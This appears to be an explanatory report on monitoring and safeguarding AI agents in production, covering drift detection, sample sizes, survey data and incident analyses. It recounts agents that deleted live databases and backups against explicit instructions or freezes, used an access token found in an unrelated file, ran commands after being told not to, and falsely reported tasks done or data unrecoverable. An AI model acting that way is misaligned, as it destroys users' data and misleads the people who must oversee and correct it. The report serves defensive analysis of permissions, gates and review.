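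The company's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and it found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. According to InfoQ (2026), one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files from her own logs and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. The symptoms she reported largely match those in the post-mortem, though it doesn't confirm all of her claims.

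These changes didn't affect companies that called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, but that interface can have problems too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Asking for a dated version of a model protects a company only partly, because the supplier may change the configuration behind a dated name and still consider it the same model (*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026).

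Chauvin and colleagues detect such changes from outside by finding short prompts for which a model's top choices of first token are nearly tied, so that the first token varies even at the lowest temperature. Even a small change in the model can alter how often each token appears, so a company can repeat the prompts later and compare the frequencies. They found suitable prompts for most of the 131 hosted endpoints they tried, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods with the same level of access. The test can show that something has changed, but not whether the agent now handles refunds worse.

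### Which evidence expires

A new model leaves the proof for rule 3 intact, but the retailer's other evidence is less durable.

| Evidence | New model or prompt | Changed tool | Different mix of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that refunds never exceed an order's price | Still valid | Valid only if the assumptions about the tool still hold | Still valid |
| Success rate from a sample | Needs a new sample | Needs a new sample | Can be recalculated if the rate for each kind of request is known |
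| Calibrated confidence threshold | Needs new calibration | Needs new calibration | Needs new calibration |

A changed tool can invalidate the proof without causing an error. Suppose the payment company adds an optional field for a goodwill credit to its refund tool. The gate still adds up only the refund amounts, so an agent that fills in the new field can pay out more than the order's price. The retailer should set its gateway to reject unknown fields. It should also review the proof whenever a tool changes, and it needs a new proof for any new rule.

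The threshold expires because any of these changes can break exchangeability, and the same stated confidence may then go with a different error rate.

### Marking saved answers

A saved answer can also become outdated when its data changes. If an accountant corrects the date of one refund from April 2 to March 30, the manager's saved count of 343 March refunds should become 344.

Zhang calls it unsound to update a saved answer only when a correction affects a row behind it, because the answer can also depend on rows that weren't in the result. This rule would be easy to check, but the corrected refund was not among the 343, so the rule would wrongly leave the answer unchanged. It also fails for "we refunded no grinders", which depends entirely on the absence of matching rows.

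He proposes recording everything an answer could depend on, including the versions of the model, prompt and tools. For the March count, this includes the refunds table and the date range. Software can then give one of three verdicts before anyone reuses the answer:

- **Fresh:** nothing has changed that could affect the answer.
- **Possibly stale:** something has changed that might affect it.
- **Undecidable:** the records needed to tell are missing, for example because the company had to delete a customer's data.

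The system must flag every answer that has changed as possibly stale, even if it also flags some that haven't. If it records only that the March refund count came from the refunds table, it will flag the count after every new refund, and the agent will rerun the query unnecessarily. Recording the date range as well avoids most of these reruns.

It is harder to tell whether a summary written by a model is out of date, because it may draw on things the model learned in training, which no record of the inputs includes. Finding that an answer is still current also doesn't show that it was right in the first place.

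### A model of the agent's behaviour

Since success rates go out of date, the company has to keep measuring them. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes software that learns how an agent behaves from its runs. A developer first defines a list of states, such as "order found" or "refund paid". The software records every move from one state to another and estimates the probability of each move from how often it has occurred. The result is a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A program called a model checker then uses this model to compute quantities such as the chance of success.

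Suppose that after finding an order, the retailer's agent requests a refund 80% of the time, searches again 15% of the time and gives up 5% of the time. If 95% of refund requests go through, and every new search leads back to the same state, the chance *s* of a paid refund satisfies

*s* = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15*s*,

so *s* ≈ 89%. The agent is in this state 1/0.85 ≈ 1.2 times per run on average. If it starts searching again 60% of the time, that rises to 2.5, which may reveal a loop before customers complain. The software can alert staff when such a number crosses a limit.

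AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani illustrates it with an agent that repairs programs. He doesn't report how many failures it catches. Developers have to choose the states by hand, repeated model checking takes considerable computing time for complex agents, and the method proves nothing about paths the agent hasn't yet taken. The states can also distinguish only what software can observe, so "refund paid" would include refunds for the wrong item. If the estimates include thousands of old runs, a recent change will barely affect them, so the company would have to give recent runs more weight.

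### How many runs it takes to notice

To find out whether the agent gives more wrong refunds than before, someone has to grade runs from before and after the change. Suppose the failure rate rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂. The number of runs needed for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (its power).

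| Failure rate before and after | Graded runs per version |
|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | about 135 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% and 3% | about 3,800 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A retailer that handles 1,000 requests a day and grades 100 of them would need more than 11 days to collect 1,140 graded runs of the new version. In that time, a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% would cause about 230 additional failures. By the same formula, detecting a drop in success from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 runs per version, which may explain why Anthropic's evaluations could miss a small decline.

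The retailer wants to stop as soon as the evidence is clear, but testing at the 5% level every day eventually raises the chance of at least one false alarm far above 5%. Sequential tests allow continuous checking without this problem. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one based on e-values to compare a hosted model's answers to a fixed set of prompts over time.

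For the retailer's failure rate, such a test could start with a score of 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and each success multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.98. If the failure rate stays at 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks it. If the rate is 4% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 400 graded runs on average.

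The test takes longer to detect a change that comes later. During 1,000 runs at the old rate, the score typically falls to about 0.002, and it then takes around 1,200 runs at 4% to reach 20. The retailer can reset the score after every known update, but each reset creates another chance of a false alarm. The test also assumes that the old rate was exactly 2%.

When the retailer introduces a new model itself, it can limit any damage by sending the model only 5% of requests at first. At 50 requests a day, collecting 1,140 runs takes 23 days, even if staff grade every one. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the change may reach every request at once, with no trial period.

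## Surveys, production logs and incident reports

The retailer can estimate how often its agent fails by grading a sample of its runs, but companies rarely publish such results. Most public knowledge about agents in companies comes from surveys, a few production logs and incident reports, and these hardly ever include a failure rate.

### What builders report about their agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They recruited the survey respondents mainly through events, an online course and professional networks. Their main results cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on far fewer answers.

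Their best-known result is that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Sixty people answered the question, which was how many steps "can execute autonomously until user input is required". Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. User input also isn't necessarily a check on the agent's work. For example, a customer service agent that looks up an order in three steps and then waits for the customer's next message would count towards the 68%.

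The paper's abstract also says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". This figure comes from a question that only 31 people answered. It asked them to select every method that gives them confidence in the quality of the output, and 23 chose a method that involves people, 16 chose one that uses models, and 12 chose both. The question didn't ask which method they rely on most. The human methods include red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail, so the 74% isn't the share of companies where someone approves each action.

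Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed use workflows whose structure they define in advance. One agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change anything. Fifteen teams have no set of test cases with expected answers and rely on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons of two versions in live use. For some work, the feedback comes late. A team whose agent prepares insurance approvals learns of mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients.

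The teams that use a language model as a judge all combine it with human review. Two of them send answers that the judge rates with low confidence to experts, and have people check a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, a team would miss the judge's high-confidence errors.

Pan and colleagues looked for agents that had reached real users, so their survey largely misses abandoned projects, and there may be many of these. According to *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026), the energy research company Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept never reached widespread deployment. Pan and colleagues also didn't measure how often agents fail, so their survey can't show whether the agents with tight step limits are more reliable than the others.

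The answers date from 2025, and companies may allow longer runs with today's models. Lorica's examples from November 2026 suggest people still make many final decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents help prepare credit memos, but people are responsible for the final analysis. The ride-hailing company Lyft doesn't prescribe every step its agents take, but it passes fraud and safety cases to people.

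Some surveys ask respondents for numbers they are unlikely to know. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. That figure is a guess unless the companies surveyed log each decision and each review.

### Whether trust fell between July and August

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed companies about agent reliability in June, July and August 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in July, 75% of agent-using firms either already allowed some production changes "based on automated evaluation results alone" or were preparing their systems to allow this within a year. The share fell to 56% in August. A production change here means releasing code or altering a live system. The question doesn't cover whether an agent may issue a refund without review.

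The June figures come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and the size of the July survey from a summary by Renascence.

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms surveyed | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow or plan unreviewed changes, share of agent-using firms | – | 75% | 56% |
| Allow or plan them, share of all firms | 66% | – | 47% |
| Already allow them, share of all firms | 34% | – | 27% |

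If July's firms included the same share of agent users as August's, and both groups were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about 6 to 32 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. But the respondents were volunteers from among VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and a separate group responded each month.

VentureBeat checked one difference between the July and August respondents, the share with the final say over AI purchases, which rose from 44% to 53%. In both months, these buyers were more willing than other respondents to allow unreviewed changes, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Among these buyers, the share willing to allow such changes fell from 88% to 61%. The July and August groups may still have differed in other ways, such as industry or company size.

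Two monthly surveys can show that two groups answered differently, but they can't establish a trend. The June figure of 66% seems to include firms without agents. The comparable August figure is 47%, and most of the difference comes from firms that were only planning such changes. The share that already allowed these changes fell from 34% to 27%, which could easily be chance. Convincing evidence of a trend would require more months of data, preferably from the same firms each time.

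In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, according to Fortune (2025). Because the question was about full trust and core processes, leaders in the other 94% could still let an agent release a low-risk change. The automation company Workato and AWS, which both sell tools for agents, sponsored the survey.

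VentureBeat also asked firms whether an agent or other AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed a customer in the past year. In June, 50% reported at least one such case, and in August 61% did. But the August figure covers only firms that test before release, so the rise may come from leaving out firms that don't.

Neither number measures how often agents fail. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day and fails on one in 10,000 will cause about 36 failures a year, so its owner would almost certainly answer yes, as would the owner of an agent that fails on one request in ten. Some of the firms that reported no failure may have had failures they didn't notice, since only about a quarter of the firms in the June survey checked the quality of live output in real time.

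### Production records

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of runs, and few companies publish both. Lorica notes that most published results come from vendors or from the companies that use the agents. These results often measure something other than failures. For example, the air-conditioning manufacturer Trane Technologies reports that an agent cut a diagnostic task from 20 minutes to about 20 seconds in an internal benchmark, but speed doesn't show whether a diagnosis is correct. Dastidar's breakdown of the commercial agent Leni includes the number of runs, but they were test tasks rather than customers' requests.

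Wu's unusually detailed record of a personal-assistant system covers 22 incidents in eight weeks, during which at least 28 failures produced no signal that a person could act on. The system had about 40 scheduled jobs. Twenty-eight failures would be 1.3% of about 2,240 runs if each job ran once a day, or 0.05% of almost 54,000 runs if each ran every hour. Even the number of runs wouldn't be enough to calculate the share of bad results, because one failure may have spoiled many runs.

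Wu also audited 15 of the incidents to see whether the system's governance checks had helped. The checks had prevented none of them but could block a repeat in 87% of cases. The retailer can expect similar results if it writes its rules mainly in response to past mistakes.

Even a complete log can be misleading. *How Much Should an Agent Remember* (2026) describes a test program that sent a model a setting the model didn't accept. The program hid the resulting error, so every task "failed" after one model call, and the log looked plausible. Anyone who calculated a failure rate from that log would have blamed the agent for the test program's fault. In another system, the agent's memory stayed empty because part of the code never saved anything to it, and nobody saw an error. The paper recommends simple checks, such as requiring a minimum number of model calls per task and confirming that the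 memory grows.

A company might instead have a language model read the transcripts and count the failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) explains why this can miss many of them. On τ²-bench, agents sounded equally confident whether or not their actions had succeeded, and the judge models treated that confidence as evidence of success. On AppWorld, another benchmark, some agents only read data and then reported that the task was done. The judge models treated their long sequences of actions as evidence of success. The retailer would still have to check its ledger, because a transcript can say "refund issued" when no refund was made.

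### Three agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2025, an agent from the software platform Replit reportedly deleted the live database of a web app that Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, had spent nine days building with it. The database held contacts of business executives. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, Fortune (2025) reports.

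Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its restore function and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. An agent working on the development database can't reach live data, so protecting that data depends much less on whether the agent follows instructions.

The coding tool Cursor has a Plan Mode that is supposed to limit an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. In December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged this but then ran more commands. It deleted files and shut down running programs. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode. This account comes from Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane isn't a neutral source, because his own company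 later lost data through Cursor. If his account is accurate, Plan Mode's restriction existed but wasn't enforced, and a proof about permissions assumes that this kind of fault doesn't occur.

**PocketOS, April 2026.** Jer Crane's company PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. He describes the following sequence:

1. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it encountered a credential that didn't match.
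2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions.
4. It sent a single request, and Railway's interface deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume contained the live database and its backups. The newest other copy was three months old.

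The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data.

Before the incident, Railway's customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on its website, but a deletion requested through the API took effect at once. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to API requests. An earlier post by Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, describes the software that schedules delayed deletions.

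Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations. But according to the summary in Plushcap's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway says that the agent used an old part of the interface and a token with access to the whole account, and that choosing a narrower token should be easier. Both could be right, since a token limited to one project might still permit every operation within it.

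The table shows which safeguards could have prevented or limited the damage.

| | Replit | Cursor | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property that failed | No changes during the freeze | No commands before the user approves | No deletion of live data |
| Permission | No access to the live database | Read-only access to files | A token that only manages domains |
| Gate | Block all changes during the freeze | Plan Mode without the bug | Delay every deletion |
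| Backup | Existed, and the data came back | Saved versions of the files | A copy outside the volume |
| Approval | Likely to help, because the freeze was clear | The user had already said no | Helpful if the request showed that the data were live |
| Left to judgement | Which changes the app needed | Whether the plan was any good | How to fix the credential |

An access token with narrower permissions, a delay before deletion or a separately stored backup would each have prevented most of the damage to PocketOS, even if the agent didn't understand what it was deleting.

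Copying the written instructions into a gate might not have prevented the deletion. The rule that PocketOS's agent later quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history. Deleting a volume at a hosting company isn't a git command, so a gate that enforced the rule literally would have allowed it. Crane and the agent both read the rule as a general ban on destruction, which is surely what its author meant.

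Both Crane and Lemkin asked their agents for an explanation. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. The PocketOS agent wrote, in what Crane calls a confession, that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model writes such explanations afterwards, in reply to a question, and they may not describe what led to the action. The Replit agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered. The log of requests is better evidence of what happened, although it doesn't show why.

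### Failures that never become incidents

An incident report can disprove a claim that something is impossible. When Crane told Railway's chief executive about the deletion, the executive replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible."

But incident reports can't be used to estimate how rare such a failure is, because nobody publishes how many times agents had access to a live database and didn't delete it. Two reported deletions in ten months could come from thousands of runs or many millions. The number of reports also depends on whether the people affected publicize the failure. Lemkin and Crane both had an audience and posted about their losses, while a firm that restores its data in an hour has little reason to tell anyone.

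Near misses are usually absent as well. If Crane's token had covered only web domains, the agent would have received an error, and the same bad decision would have had no consequences. The retailer can collect such cases from its gate, which logs every call it refuses. A rise in refused refunds would be a warning even if no customer had lost money.

The failures in these three cases were also easy to see. A missing database stops people from working. But a refund for the grinder instead of the coffee machine leaves a valid entry in the ledger, and the customer may not complain if the error is in her favour. Anthropic's coding agent got worse for weeks before the company identified the causes, and no single action marked the start of the decline.

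Public incident databases can add their own errors. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-written summary that mentions a 30-hour outage. Crane instead says that after 30 hours Railway still hadn't given him a clear answer about recovery, and that by then his customers were working again with the old backup. Anyone averaging outage lengths from such entries would include a figure that its source doesn't support.

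### What a human approval adds

A person can use information that the gate doesn't check. A supervisor who reads the customer's message about a leaking coffee machine can stop a proposed refund for a grinder, even though it breaks none of the three rules. She can also decide whether a fault after fourteen months deserves a refund.

To do this, she needs to see facts that software has looked up, not just the agent's summary. PocketOS's agent later said it believed it was deleting a test volume to fix the credential. If it had asked for permission to do that, a busy engineer might well have agreed. The request should instead show, for example, that the volume holds the live database and its only recent backups. For a refund, the supervisor should see the customer's own words and the order from the database.

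Reviewers also miss errors that look plausible. In a study of access policies by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, unaided participants got only 39% right on the hardest part. Wu calls failures "fail-plausible" when they mislead an observer rather than just go unnoticed.

Careful review is harder when there are many requests. Reviewing 1,000 refunds a day at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. If 20 of them are wrong, a supervisor who approves everything without reading is still right 98% of the time, so nobody can tell from her accuracy that she has stopped checking.

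The retailer can measure this by planting wrong proposals, with a safeguard that prevents their execution. If the supervisor catches 35 of 50, her detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, about 0.6% would still be wrong after her review. The true figure would be higher if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, which is likely if they are all refunds for far too much money.

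An approval also has to come from a person. The database toolmaker Prisma used to ask for confirmation before a command that erased all data, and it now describes this prompt as "One `y` away from disaster." An agent that can run the command can usually also type the "y" that confirms it. When later versions detect an agent, they refuse to run the most destructive commands until a person consents. This works only if the software recognizes the agent, so Crane wants a confirmation that agents can't complete, for instance through a text message to the owner's phone.

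Human approval has to depend on what an action can do, for example whether anyone can reverse it, and not only on how many steps the agent has taken. PocketOS lost its database through one request, so a rule requiring human input every ten steps, or even every two, could have allowed that request.

When an action is hard to judge in advance, a delay may work better than an approval. Railway's 48-hour delay gives the owner time to undo a deletion that nobody questioned beforehand. That would have been enough for Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes. It wouldn't help with a file that nobody opens until the end of the month. A similar delay for refunds would give staff time to correct mistakes, but every customer would wait longer for the money.

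### What a supplier could promise

Crane also asks hosting companies to publish binding commitments on recovery. A promise to restore deleted data within, say, four hours would have covered his loss, and both sides could have checked whether Railway kept it. A promise of availability wouldn't have been enough, because Railway's service was running and carried out the request it received.

The retailer could ask the supplier of its agent platform for a similar commitment that the gateway will deny every call without a matching permit. A single logged call could prove a violation. A promise that 98% of refunds will be correct is harder to write because the two companies would have to agree on which requests count, who grades them and how many they sample. Whether the supplier kept that promise would also depend partly on the retailer's own records and rules. If it's unclear from the policy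 whether a leak after fourteen months is a defect, the companies could disagree about whether the agent made a mistake.
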